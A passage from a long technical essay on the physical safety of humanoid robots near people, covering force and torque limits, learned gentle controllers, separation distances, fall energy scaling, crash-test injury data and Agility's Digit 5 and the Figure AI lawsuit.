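where F is the force at the wrist sensor, F_max is 30 N, and α and θ are constants. With no contact, F is zero and the limit is the full 30 N. As F rises, the limit falls.

If α is 0.14 and θ is 1.44 N, the limit drops to 4.2 N when the arm pushes on a rigid surface with 20 N. If the arm then pushes exactly as hard as the limit allows each time, the next limits are 5.6, 4.7 and 5.2 N, and the sequence settles at 5 N. If the rule were too steep near 5 N, the limit would keep jumping up and down instead. In 20 tests where the controller commanded 20 N against a rigid stop, the force took an average of 0.3 seconds to come within 1 N of the 5 N target.

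That is far too slow for the first peak of an impact, and the proof doesn't cover impacts because it assumes that the measured force always equals the last command. It also assumes that the sensor works. If the sensor fails and reads zero, the limit stays at 30 N. Even then, an engineer can state the highest force that will be commanded along each axis, which nobody can do for a policy that is gentle only because of its training.

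The experiment partly supports the complaint about fixed limits. When people steered the arm to demonstrate the task, they succeeded every time under the adaptive rule and took 4.5 seconds on average. Under a limit that stayed the same with or without contact, they succeeded 90% of the time and took 5.2 seconds. The adaptive rule is a one-line formula that involves no learning, but it responds to all contact in the same way. An arm limited to 5 N vertically couldn't lift a 1 kg box, which weighs 9.8 N, so a person or another system still has to decide when a higher limit is appropriate.

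### When the force estimate or the simulation is wrong

A learned controller can detect when it needs more force, but it relies on an estimate of the contact that may be poor. Do, Trinh and colleagues (2026) worked with a 70 kg humanoid, twice the weight of the G1. In *CompliantWBC*, they describe their network's estimate of outside forces as deliberately coarse. They added a second network to correct its errors and limited each correction to 5 centimetres of movement, which changes the intended force by at most 10 N at a stiffness of 200 N/m. They criticise earlier methods for having no such bound, but theirs applies only to the correction. The main network's output has no comparable force limit.

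Even a perfect estimate of the present force would not be enough to predict the force of the robot's next movement. *Learning Force-Reactive Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2026) points out that the force produced by moving the target a given distance depends on the stiffness of whatever the robot is touching, which is unknown. Suppose the hand behaves like a spring of 200 N/m and its target lies 5 centimetres inside the surface. A wall then receives 10 N, while a cushion as soft as the hand receives 5 N. The study addresses this by measuring the force at the wrist, which would not detect contact at the elbow or shoulder.

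The simulated people are crude as well. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their springs leave out friction and the way human tissue deforms, and that their recordings produced only small forces at the shoulder. Parsuram and colleagues trained their yielding behaviour only on forces that did not make the simulated robot fall. The underlying motion-copying network was trained with loads of up to 30 N on each arm. In simulation, it failed on 2% of new movements with no load, 5% with pulls of up to 40 N on both hands, and 13% with pulls of up to 60 N. A person who stumbles and grabs the robot's arm could easily pull harder than that, which would put the policy in a situation its training had left out, as with the thrashing robots of 2025.

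### Fewer calls on the backstop

Supporters of gentle training can accept all this and still argue that the training makes a non-learned backstop more effective, because the backstop has to act only when the policy pushes too hard. In the ContactRL simulations, the share of attempts above 50 N fell from 52% to 0.2%, so a backstop set at 50 N would have had to act 260 times less often. If the backstop failed once in 10,000 times it was needed, it would let a dangerous contact through about once in 19,000 attempts with the rough policy and once in five million with the gentle one.

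The comparison overstates the advantage of the gentle policy, since the rough one had no incentive to limit force, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact figure. Fewer interventions also mean fewer interrupted tasks and, for a robot that has to balance, fewer sudden stops that might make it fall. An operator would have less reason to loosen a limit that rarely interrupts the robot.

Multiplying the two safeguards' failure probabilities is valid only if they fail independently. A torque limit with its own sensors works the same way in situations the network did not encounter in training. But if the policy and the backstop share a force sensor, a single fault can make the policy push harder and prevent the backstop from detecting it. Gentle training also leaves the worst case unchanged, because if the policy pushes as hard as it can, only the backstop's setting limits the force on the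 person.

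## The case for keeping people at a distance or making the robot smaller

Clutches, certified electronics and gentle training all affect what the motors do, but none of them keeps a robot that has lost its balance from falling. Some engineers therefore prefer to keep people away from a full-size walking robot, make it smaller and lighter, or replace its legs with wheels.

### Rodney Brooks's argument

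Rodney Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that full-size walking humanoids are not safe for people to be near. He has built humanoid robots since 1992, first at MIT and then at Rethink Robotics, which sold thousands of them to factories. He also has a commercial interest in the question, because the company he works at now makes wheeled warehouse robots, and investors have asked him why it makes them when humanoids are coming.

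The argument begins with how people walk. Human tendons, especially the Achilles, store energy at each step and return it at the next. Some mechanical walkers can descend a gentle slope without a motor. Today's humanoids are stiff and rely on powerful electric motors. When the robot starts to tip, the motors swing its limbs rapidly to recover, which puts a lot of energy into the body. If the recovery works, the legs get rid of this energy by pushing against the ground over the next few hundred milliseconds. If it fails, the energy stays in the legs, which swing through the air and can severely injure anyone they hit.

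Brooks believes most makers use a decades-old balancing method based on force sensors in the soles, with reinforcement learning added on top. This is partly a guess, since he describes the companies as tight-lipped. The argument doesn't depend on which method they use, because any controller that recovers from a stumble by moving the limbs quickly has to put energy into them.

A reader of the essay suggested that a falling robot could cut power to its motors once they exceeded a certain speed. Brooks replied that the limbs would still be moving, "like an axe falling on you", and that nobody wants a heavy metal machine to fall on them anyway. A limit at the joints could reduce the energy in the swinging legs, but it might cause more falls and wouldn't make the robot lighter.

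Brooks therefore advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size walking robot. He expects no such robot to be certified to share space with people until someone invents a much safer way to walk on two legs. The advice comes partly from experience. Asked about Agility Robotics' humanoid, Digit, he answered that he had been far too close to one when it fell a few years earlier, and hadn't dared go near a walking one since.

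### Twice the height, sixteen times the energy

Brooks warns that the many people who have stood next to a half-size humanoid and felt safe have learned little about how safe a full-size one is. If every length doubles, the volume and therefore the mass increase eightfold (2³), and he concludes that the robot needs eight times as much energy to balance.

That is too low. Brooks gets the figure from the formula F = ma, which says that the same acceleration takes eight times the force. Energy is force times distance, and the distances double as well. For a fall, if s is the factor by which every length grows,

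E = mgh ∝ s³ × s = s⁴

where m is the robot's mass, g the acceleration due to gravity and h the height through which its centre of mass drops. Doubling the height therefore gives 16 times the energy. A robot 50% taller has about 5 times the energy, compared with 3.4 by Brooks's method. The robot that is twice as tall also takes about 40% longer to fall, which gives a bystander slightly more time to get out of the way.

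Real robots don't follow this scaling exactly. Brooks points out that a limb's strength depends on its cross-section, which grows only with the square of its length, so a bigger robot may need proportionally thicker legs. Agility's latest model, Digit 5, is 1.81 metres tall and weighs 129 kg, according to 凤凰网's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026). Unitree's G1 is 1.32 metres tall and weighs about 35 kg. If mass grew with the cube of height, a G1 enlarged to Digit's height would weigh about 90 kg. Digit is over 40% heavier than that.

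### How far away is far enough?

Brooks doesn't derive the three metres, but the standard for collaborative robots has a formula for this kind of distance. Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot has to begin stopping while the gap between it and the person is still at least

S = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z

Here v_h is the person's speed, which engineers assume is 1.6 m/s if it isn't measured, and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. T_r is the time the robot needs to detect the person and react, T_s is the time it then needs to stop, and B is the distance it covers while braking. C allows for an outstretched arm that the sensors may miss, and Z allows for errors in the measured positions of the robot and the person.

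Suppose a humanoid is walking towards someone at 1 m/s. It needs 0.3 seconds to react and another second to stop, and covers half a metre as it brakes.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person keeps walking | 1.6 × (0.3 + 1.0) | 2.08 |
| Robot moves before it brakes | 1.0 × 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Robot brakes | ½ × 1.0 × 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Outstretched arm | assumed | 0.85 |
| Position errors | assumed | 0.15 |
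| Total | | 3.88 |

With these numbers, three metres is not excessive. The person covers more than half of that distance while the robot reacts and stops, so a quicker stop would reduce it most. If the robot slows to 0.3 m/s well in advance and brakes at the same rate, the distance falls to 2.1 metres.

Under the formula, a stopped robot also counts as harmless. That is reasonable for an arm bolted to the floor, but a humanoid can topple after it stops, and a 1.8-metre robot reaches roughly 1.8 metres further when it falls. Adding this to the distance in the example gives 5.7 metres.

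### What Agility learned from Digit

Agility Robotics has more experience than most companies in making a walking robot stop safely. The company says that up to the third generation of its Digit robot, the only safety function was a remote emergency stop. It then added a safety controller outside the robot, which created a new hazard because Digit would fall over if it lost communication with the controller.

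Agility next moved the safety controller into the robot. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025) reports that the controller provides safety functions at performance level d, the grade that DGUV expects of a force-limited arm. The company also added a category 1 stop, which brings Digit to a controlled halt before cutting its power, even if the robot has lost communication. The customer's staff received a pendant they could use to intervene.

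Agility Robotics still did not consider this enough to guarantee the safety of people working around the robot, so every deployed Digit is surrounded by barriers that form a "workcell". Daniel Diez, the company's chief business officer, says in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) that a warehouse can't hold 150 robots if each needs a "10-by-20" set of plexiglass walls. If the dimensions are in feet, each workcell covers about 19 square metres, and 150 would cover about 2,800.

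### Cooperative safety and Digit 5

Agility's approach to moving robots out of workcells is what it calls cooperative safety, which it defines as working in the same space as people, at a safe distance, without barriers. Robert Little, a reader commenting on The Robot Report's *Agility Robotics shows off latest advances for Digit humanoid* (2025), says people can be in the same room as a cooperatively safe robot but not near it, whereas they can work right beside a collaboratively safe one.

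Agility itself does not always keep to that distinction. In the Claims Journal article, Diez describes cooperative safety as the ability to work "in close proximity with people". In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, an Agility representative gives the example of a humanoid that meets someone in an aisle. The robot must first recognise that this is a person rather than a stone pillar, then power off parts of itself so that it can't endanger them. The launch coverage does not give a minimum distance in metres, which would make the promise easier to judge.

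Agility Robotics unveiled Digit 5 on 15 September 2026 (*Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work*, 2026). The robot can carry 22.7 kg, about 40% more than its predecessor, and reach up to 2.2 metres. Its battery lasts 90 minutes and recharges in nine minutes.

Digit 5 adds sensors and AI algorithms to detect people nearby, and the robot then steers clear, stops, squats or sits down. Lights and sounds warn people before it moves. 凤凰网 also describes a separate safety controller that starts a graduated response when someone comes too close. In October, Agility announced a partnership with FORT Robotics for customers that run many robots at once. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a pendant that lets a manager halt a robot immediately, and systems that let the robot detect people beyond the range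 of its own sensors.

Having the robot sit down is a sensible answer to part of Brooks's argument. Halving the height of its centre of mass halves the energy it can release in a fall. But the robot has to sit before the person arrives. If sitting took two seconds after the stop in the earlier example, the person would cover another 3.2 metres, so the robot would have to react when the person was about 7 metres away.

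Removing the barriers may also save less space than it seems. A circle with a radius of 3.9 metres covers about 47 square metres, two and a half times the area of Diez's workcell. People can walk through the circle, which is an advantage over a wall, but the robot has to slow down or stop whenever they do. This may hardly matter in a quiet warehouse, but in a busy aisle Digit could spend much of its shift slowed or stopped.

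Most of the evidence for Digit 5 is still to come:

- Agility is aiming for a CE mark, which it needs for sale in the European Union, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Le Digit 5 d'Agility gagne de nouvelles jambes, batteries et améliorations* (2026), an AI-written summary of The Robot Report's coverage.
- The person detector runs on a computing platform from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Part of the platform's safety software is only in early access for developers, according to NVIDIA.
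- In July 2025, Automation World reported that the planned ISO standard for robots that must balance should be complete within four years.
- Customers can apply for early access in the first half of 2027, and general sales should begin late that year. eWeek's *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* had earlier reported that the first units would reach customers in December 2026, with wider use to follow once Agility had collected safety data.

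Agility also has to show that Digit 5 rarely falls. Le Fil Robotique reports that the company says it tested this by suddenly removing the floor beneath the robot, which took a corrective step and kept hold of its load. The recovery is impressive, but a single demonstration doesn't give a rate of falls per thousand hours, which a customer would need to decide how close people may stand.

A year earlier, someone writing on Agility's behalf in the comments on Brooks's essay called a 24-month roadmap to a collaboratively safe robot "conservative". Brooks replied that they shouldn't expect it that soon. If Digit 5 goes on sale in late 2027, Agility will have roughly kept to its schedule, though with a robot designed for the more modest goal of cooperative safety.

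### Smaller and lighter robots

A maker can reduce the energy of a fall instead of moving people away. The table compares Digit 5 with four lighter robots, using their makers' approximate figures. The last column is mass times height, which is proportional to the energy of a fall if each robot's centre of mass is at the same fraction of its height.

| Robot | Base | Height (m) | Mass (kg) | Energy if it topples, relative to Digit 5 |
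|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 5 (Agility) | Legs | 1.81 | 129 | 100% |
| Neo (1X) | Legs | 1.68 | 30 | 22% |
| G1 (Unitree) | Legs | 1.32 | 35 | 20% |
| Pepper (Aldebaran) | Wheels | 1.2 | 28 | 14% |
| NAO (Aldebaran) | Legs | 0.57 | 5.5 | 1% |

Neo is nearly as tall as Digit but weighs less than a quarter as much. Brooks assumes that a robot has to be full-sized to work in human spaces and that a larger robot must be heavier, but Neo's low weight suggests that the second assumption is too strong. 1X says that Neo's low weight, soft covering and tendon-driven joints make it suitable for homes.

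A light robot can still be strong. 1X says that Neo can lift about 70 kg, so a customer can learn little from its weight about how hard it could squeeze someone, and it needs a force limit as much as a heavy robot does. A small robot can also do harm when it falls. A toppling G1 releases over 200 joules, and its head could hit an adult's thigh or a toddler's head.

Small robots also do less. Unitree rates the G1's arms for 2 to 3 kg each, which is enough for a cup or a small parcel but not for the crates that Digit moves. A robot the size of NAO can't reach a kitchen worktop. Small robots are therefore less suited to warehouse work than to performances, teaching and research, which account for most humanoid shipments today.

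### Wheels instead of legs

Brooks expects that humanoids will soon have wheels instead of feet and that people will still call them humanoids. He considers wheeled robots inherently safer than a machine that can fall on someone if it loses power, but says safety approval is very hard to get even for wheeled robots. Claims Journal also describes legged humanoids as less predictable near people and a bigger safety risk than similar machines on wheels.

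A wheeled robot stays upright with its motors off as long as its centre of mass is above the area between its wheels, so a safety controller can simply cut the power.

A wide base also allows harder braking. When a robot brakes, it starts to tip forward once its deceleration exceeds

a = g b / h

where b is the horizontal distance from the centre of mass to the front wheels and h is the height of the centre of mass. With b at 0.3 metres and h at 0.6 metres, the limit is 4.9 m/s². If the robot brakes at a more cautious 3 m/s² from the same walking speed of 1 m/s, it stops in a third of a second. The separation distance in the earlier example drops from 3.9 to 2.5 metres, with no need to add the length of a fallen robot.

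A push can still tip a wheeled robot over. If this one weighs 80 kg, a steady push of about 200 N at a height of 1.2 metres is enough, and a person who stumbles against it could easily push that hard. A robot that balances on two wheels side by side loses most of the advantage of having wheels, because it falls when its motors stop. Brooks expects the first wheeled humanoids to have only two wheels.

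The main objection to wheels is that they can't climb stairs or step over clutter. This matters in homes but much less in warehouses and factories, which mostly have flat floors and are Agility's first targets. Agility argues that Digit's shape lets it fit existing shelves, aisles and workstations, so the customer doesn't have to rebuild anything. A wheeled robot that lifts heavy boxes to 2.2 metres needs a broad or heavy base, which may not fit everywhere that a person does. For many sites, though, widening the aisles slightly would probably be easier than proving that a 129 kg biped won't fall on anyone.

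### Work that requires touch

Keeping people at a distance can't protect someone the robot is supposed to touch, as Brooks himself points out. People will expect humanoids in home care to help them stand, wash and get in and out of bed, and will want to lean on them. Distance is hard to keep even during ordinary housework. In a room four metres square, nobody can get three metres away from a robot in the middle, because the corners are only 2.8 metres from the centre.

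Agility Robotics replies that industry should come first. Diez told Bloomberg, whose report Claims Journal republished, that "the path to getting to the home is through industry." A factory can train its staff and control who enters, so Agility can test its assumptions about the people near the robot. The company plans to move on to places such as hospital storerooms, then to counters where the robot meets the public, and eventually to homes. It expects each step to require more advanced technology and stronger evidence than the one before.

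The plan has merit because time in factories can show how often the robot falls and how often it fails to notice someone. But the existing record is short. Digit has worked for more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites. Even with no dangerous failures in that time, the true rate could be as high as one in about 22,000 hours, at 95% confidence, while performance level d requires less than one per million hours. Digit also worked those hours behind barriers, so they provide no evidence about how it behaves with people close by.

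More hours of cooperative work would not provide the data needed for care work either, because a robot that always keeps its distance produces no data on safe contact. A care robot would also need force limits, and the current ones may be too low for it. Supporting a third of a 70 kg person's weight while helping them up requires about 230 N. If the robot did this with one arm around the person's chest, the force would exceed the collaborative-robot standard's 140 N limit for sustained contact with the chest.

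## Does limiting joint torque limit injury?

A robot can injure someone by pressing steadily, by striking, or by concentrating its force on a small patch of skin. In most arm postures, a torque limit caps how hard the robot can press. It protects much less against a blow, because a limb gains energy for as long as the motor pushes it. A torque limit also can't make a sharp edge safe.

### From 140 newtons to 84 joules

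If the shoulder of the 6 kg arm in the earlier chest example can exert at most 84 N·m, then a hand 0.6 metres from the shoulder can push steadily with at most 84/0.6 = 140 N, ignoring friction and the arm's weight. This equals the limit for sustained pressing on the chest. A clutch or a certified drive could enforce the torque limit whatever the learned policy commanded.

Now let the arm swing freely before it hits anyone. The work a motor does is its torque times the angle it turns through, so over one radian (57 degrees) the shoulder can put 84 joules into the arm. The hand then moves at

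v = √(2E/m) = √(2 × 84 / 6) ≈ 5.3 m/s

The swing takes less than a quarter of a second. Under the standard's collision model, this arm may hit a person's chest at up to 0.78 m/s, which corresponds to 1.8 joules, if the person is free to step back. The arm exceeds that energy after turning 1.2 degrees, when the hand has moved 1.3 centimetres. By the end of the swing it has 47 times the permitted energy, even though the torque has stayed within its limit throughout.

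A lower torque limit doesn't solve the problem. To keep the arm from gaining more than 1.8 joules over one radian of motion, the limit would have to be 1.8 N·m, or 3 N at the hand, which is too little to lift a full cup of coffee. So the robot also needs a limit on speed or energy. A speed limit alone isn't enough either, because a hand already resting against someone can still press with the motor's full torque.

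The two limits also affect each other. The clutch example used the formula F = P + √(P² + kmv²) for the peak force when a motor keeps pushing with a force P during an impact. Even at zero speed this gives 2P, so a 140 N push applied suddenly to the chest of someone standing against a wall can produce 280 N, the whole allowance for a brief contact. Solving for v gives the highest speed that keeps the peak force at F:

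v = √((F² − 2FP) / km)

With F at 280 N, a chest stiffness k of 25,000 N/m and a mass m of 6 kg, this gives the following speeds:

| Shoulder torque during the impact | Push at the hand | Highest speed against a trapped chest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 N·m (motor off at contact) | 0 N | 0.72 m/s |
| 42 N·m | 70 N | 0.51 m/s |
| 60 N·m | 100 N | 0.39 m/s |
| 84 N·m | 140 N | 0 m/s |

The chest is soft enough that the force takes 24 to 49 milliseconds to peak, so a fast collision detector could cut the robot's push in time to allow a somewhat higher speed limit. Without a reliable detector, an engineer has to choose the torque and speed limits together.

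### Straight arms and leaning bodies

Dividing torque by reach gives the correct force only when the arm pushes at right angles to the line between shoulder and hand. In general, a steady push of force F puts a torque of F × r on each joint, where r is the distance from the joint to the line along which the force acts. No joint can exceed its torque limit τ, so the push can't exceed the smallest value of τ/r among the joints. If the line of force passes through a joint, r is zero and that joint's torque limit does not restrict the push.

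An almost straight arm that pushes along its own length comes close to this. The line of force passes through the shoulder and very near the elbow, which is why the arm works like the car jack described earlier. If the upper arm and forearm each have length l, and the hand is a short distance d from full reach, the elbow lies about √(ld) from the line, so

F ≈ τ / √(ld)

where τ is the elbow's torque. With 30-centimetre segments and a modest elbow limit of 20 N·m, the arm can press with about 115 N when it is 10 centimetres short of full reach, 365 N at 1 centimetre and 1,155 N at 1 millimetre. The shoulder's limit makes no difference. Since the hand has so little distance left to travel, the danger is greatest for parts of the body that hardly give, such as the face.

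Haddadin and colleagues note that measures based on head acceleration do not capture this hazard, because the hand closes slowly. They simulated their research arm, the LWR III, straightening against a person's upper jaw at its maximum joint speed. With collision detection set to 2% of the maximum joint torque, the arm drew back before the force was high enough to break the bone, but this protection depends on the detector. In a fixed workcell, an installer can keep people out of the dangerous zone. Haddadin and colleagues do not think anyone can rule out such accidents where people and robots share a changing workspace.

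A humanoid can also press with its weight. Suppose a 70 kg robot leans on someone with a straight, horizontal arm, its hand 1.3 metres above the floor and its centre of mass 0.3 metres in front of its feet. If the ankles are slack, the hand pushes with

F = 70 × 9.81 × 0.3 / 1.3 ≈ 158 N

This force is above the 140 N limit, although the shoulder and elbow exert no torque. The robot's weight can also protect the person, because a standing robot that pushes much harder than this with one hand will usually push itself over backwards. It can therefore use the full force of a straight arm only with something solid behind it. Squeezing a person between two arms needs no such support, since the arms push against each other.

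Speeds add up along a limb. If the waist, shoulder and elbow each move the hand at 0.5 m/s in the same direction, the hand moves at 1.5 m/s and has nine times the energy that one joint would give it. Two hands pressing on the same chest double the total force. A safety controller that checks each joint separately can therefore allow a movement whose combined speed or force is dangerous. The controller has to calculate the speed and force at the hand from all the joints together.

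### What the crash tests found

The best evidence on hard impacts comes from robot crash tests that researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) published between about 2007 and 2009. They drove the LWR III into a standard car-crash dummy at 0.2 to 2.0 m/s at the crash-test centre of the German Automobile Club (ADAC). Every reading for the head, neck and chest fell in the lowest quarter of the best band in Euro NCAP, the European safety rating scheme for cars.

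The arm then struck a volunteer on the chest, abdomen and shoulder at up to 2.7 m/s and on the head at up to 1.5 m/s. The team had programmed it to carry on after detecting the collision, and the volunteer was unhurt. Reacting to the collision would have made little difference, because the motors could not remove energy from the arm quickly enough. In the dummy tests, the injury readings stayed the same even when the reaction was triggered by an accelerometer in the striker, an almost ideal detector.

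To find out how much a robot's weight matters, the team drove three industrial robots into a simplified dummy head. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues, in *Injury Evaluation of Human-Robot Impacts* (2008), report the results as Head Injury Criterion scores:

HIC = Δt × a^2.5

Here a is the head's average acceleration, in multiples of gravity, over a time window Δt. The tester chooses the window, up to 36 milliseconds, that gives the highest score. An acceleration of 50 g for 10 milliseconds scores about 177, and scores up to 650 count as very low injury.

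At speeds up to 2 m/s, a 235 kg robot and a 2,350 kg robot had nearly the same injury scores. Even at its top speed of 3.7 m/s, the heavier robot scored only 246, which corresponds to a 3.6% chance of serious injury. When it kicked a football at full speed, the ball flew only 2 metres.

The collision model explains why weight made so little difference. If a robot of effective mass m_R hits a head of mass m_H that is free to move, the peak force, as a fraction of what an infinitely heavy robot would produce, is

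√(m_R / (m_R + m_H))

With the standard's head mass of 4.4 kg, a 6 kg arm produces 76% of the impact force that an infinitely heavy arm would produce at the same speed. Haddadin and colleagues calculate that about 17 kg is enough for 90%. Beyond that, being hit by the robot at 2 m/s is much like running into a wall at 2 m/s. Making an arm lighter therefore noticeably reduces the force of a free impact only if the arm is already fairly light, while slowing it down reduces the force at any weight.

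A collision with a low score can still injure a person. Car-safety engineers devised the criterion to separate life-threatening crashes from survivable ones, and Haddadin and colleagues conclude that it is the wrong measure for robots. They recommend using contact force to judge the risk of broken bones. By their estimate, a heavy robot can break most facial bones at 0.5 to 1 m/s, while the forehead withstands about 2 m/s. They deliberately assumed very stiff bones, which may overstate the danger by about a factor of two. Their 2009 paper, *The "DLR Crash Report"*, set out to verify their earlier findings with the automobile club's standard equipment.

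The same research includes drop tests on the heads of corpses, in which impacts below 50 joules usually caused no fracture and those between 50 and 100 joules broke the skull. Another study found forehead fractures from 37 joules. If the 6 kg arm swings with 84 joules and hits a head that is free to move, the collision model estimates that about 35 joules go into the head. If the head is against a wall, nearly all 84 can go into it. The swing could therefore plausibly fracture a skull, even though the arm's steady push is gentle enough for someone's chest.

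### Trapped between robot and wall

Robot mass matters a great deal when the person can't recoil. Haddadin and colleagues simulated each robot hitting a clamped head at 2 m/s and then braking as hard as it could.

| Robot | Weight | Effective mass | Force on the upper jaw | Force on the forehead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LWR III | 14 kg | 4 kg | 1.2 kN | 3.5 kN |
| KUKA KR3 | 54 kg | 12 kg | 2.2 kN | 6.9 kN |
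| KUKA KR6 | 235 kg | 67 kg | 5.1 kN | 16.3 kN |
| KUKA KR500 | 2,350 kg | 1,870 kg | 23.6 kN | 86.3 kN |

By their criteria, all of these impacts would break the bone except the LWR III's blow to the forehead. The force grows roughly with the square root of the effective mass, as the collision model predicts for a body part that can't move. Halving the LWR III's speed to 1 m/s lowered the force on the jaw to 0.6 kN, which would not break it. Injuries to a clamped chest were more severe with heavier robots, and the largest robot could cause fatal injuries.

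The 235 kg robot showed the same effect when it cracked a coconut by clamping it. A coconut breaks at about the same force as a human forehead. The team concludes that free impacts are "by far less dangerous than being crushed". This matches a report by the United Auto Workers, an American union, in which most of the recorded robot injuries involved clamping.

A humanoid can trap someone in more ways than an arm bolted to a bench. It can push a person against any wall, shelf or worktop it walks past, close its arms around them, or catch a hand between its forearm and upper arm. Workplace designers can't remove all of these hazards in advance, so the limits for trapped body parts would often have to apply.

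### Edges and points

Even a gentle push can injure if the contact area is small. The permitted force is the permitted pressure times the area, and the standard allows 120 N/cm² on the chest. The arm's 140 N is just acceptable when spread over 1.2 square centimetres, about the size of a fingertip. The same force applied through the tip of a flat screwdriver measuring 6 by 1 millimetres produces more than 2,300 N/cm², about 19 times the limit. To comply while holding the screwdriver, the arm could push with only 7.2 N, which means limiting shoulder torque to 4.3 N·m.

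Park, Haddadin and colleagues (2011) point out in *Designing Optimally Safe Robot Surface Properties* that the usual injury criteria, force and head acceleration, don't account for bruises and cuts. They instead assess injury by the stress in the skin, which depends on the robot's surface as well as its motion.

For hands, newer data relate such injuries to impact speed. In *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets*, Kirschner, Yang and colleagues (2024) swung a pendulum weighted like a light robot arm (3 to 9 kg) into pigs' feet, which resemble human hands. The feet hung from a second pendulum, weighted to represent either a hand and forearm or a whole arm, so they could recoil as a free hand would. The team struck them with three aluminium tools at speeds from 0.25 to 2 m/s.

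Of the 714 valid impacts, 94 left no mark, 268 left an imprint and 333 cut the skin. The other 19 went deeper and damaged tendon or bone. The table gives the share of impacts that cut the skin, with ranges covering the two weightings.

| Tool | All speeds up to 2 m/s | Below 1 m/s | Below 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-angled wedge | 20–32% | 0–8% | 0% |
| Pointed corner | 54–63% | 25–32% | 0–17% |
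| Edge of a 1.5 mm sheet | 40–41% | 6% | 0% |

No impact below 1 m/s damaged tendon or bone. No impact at any speed broke a bone right through, although some had in the group's earlier tests on clamped specimens. A speed limit of 0.5 m/s would therefore prevent most cuts in free impacts, though not all cuts from a pointed object. The example arm, with its 84 N·m shoulder, reaches 0.5 m/s after the hand has moved about 5 millimetres, so the torque limit would add almost no protection.

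The figures are only a rough guide to injuries in living people. Pig skin can be thinner than the skin on the back of a human hand or more than twice as thick, and the pendulum had no motor to keep pushing it after contact. The team did not test clamped hands in this study, and a clamped hand would probably suffer worse cuts at the same speed.

### The allegations against Figure AI

Public data on how hard full-size humanoids hit are scarce, and the most prominent figures come from a lawsuit. Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the Californian humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that Figure fired him for warning its executives that the robots were dangerous.

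The complaint alleges that in impact tests in July 2025, the company's Figure 02 robot moved at "super-human speed" and generated forces "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain" (quoted in Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*). Gruendel estimated that this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. The complaint also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee, and left a gash about 6 millimetres deep in the stainless-steel door. Landymore, in *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs*, also reports an allegation that the chief engineer had a safety feature removed because he disliked its appearance.

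Figure denies the claims. A spokesperson said Gruendel was "terminated for poor performance" and that the company would "thoroughly discredit" the allegations in court. As of early December 2026, none of the allegations had been tested at trial, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026).

A ruling may not settle how hard the robot hits, because the case is about retaliation, as the law firm DDG explains in its summary, *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025). California protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. If an employer dismisses an employee within 90 days of a complaint about working conditions, the state presumes retaliation unless the employer can show otherwise. Gruendel could win without proving that the force measurements were correct, and correct measurements would not guarantee a win.

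The two alleged ratios are at least compatible. If the pain threshold was the standard's 280 N limit for a brief blow to the hand or chest, twenty times that is 5,600 N. Haddadin and colleagues cite research in which the forehead fractured at 2,000 to 3,000 N when the contact area was small, so 5,600 N would be about twice the fracture force. If the threshold was instead the 130 N limit for the skull, twenty times that is only 2,600 N, and the second ratio would be hard to support. The result would also depend on whether the robot struck something fixed or something free to recoil.

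Even if the allegation is true, the robot need not have had exceptionally strong joints. If we scale up DLR's figure for a clamped forehead, the 6 kg arm would produce 5,600 N at about 2.6 m/s. With shoulder torque limited to 84 N·m, the arm would reach that speed after turning 14 degrees. If DLR's model overstates the force by a factor of two, the arm would have to turn about 56 degrees, which is still an ordinary swing. A torque limit low enough for sustained contact with someone's chest would not have ruled out the alleged blow, but a certified speed limit could have.

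### Matching limits to injuries

A torque limit is thus necessary for a robot that touches people, but each type of injury calls for further limits:

| Injury | Limits that bound it |
|---|---|
| Bruising or crushing by a bent arm that presses steadily | Torque at every joint, with an allowance for the weight of the arm and its load |
| Crushing by a nearly straight limb or a leaning body | Torque, plus a ban on straight-limb postures near people or a sensitive contact detector; for leaning, also a limit on the robot's weight or posture |
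| Bruises and broken bones from a free blow | Speed at the point of contact; padding and low effective mass also help |
| Broken bones and internal injuries when someone is trapped | Speed, effective mass and torque together |
| Cuts and punctures | Rounded surfaces and guarded tools; low speed for free contact, and very low force if the person is trapped |

Pagliarani and colleagues likewise list speed, reflected inertia, concentrated geometry, stored elastic energy and gravity among the ways a robot that looks compliant can still do harm, and they call for separate criteria for clamping and sharp contact. For a general-purpose humanoid, the hardest hazard to limit is probably the one in the last row of the table, the object it is holding. Its maker can round off its hands but can't know whether they will hold a sponge or a kitchen knife. A torque or speed limit that is safe with the sponge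 may not be safe with the knife, so either someone has to restrict what the robot may carry near people, or the robot has to recognise what is in its hand, which would probably take another neural network.

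## Can a robot that must balance stay within force limits?

A collaborative arm's motors can be as weak as its task allows, because a bench carries the arm's weight. A humanoid's legs have to carry the whole robot, which takes more force than the standard permits against any part of a person. A torque limit also cannot remove the energy of a fall, because that energy comes from gravity.

### A 70 kg robot standing still

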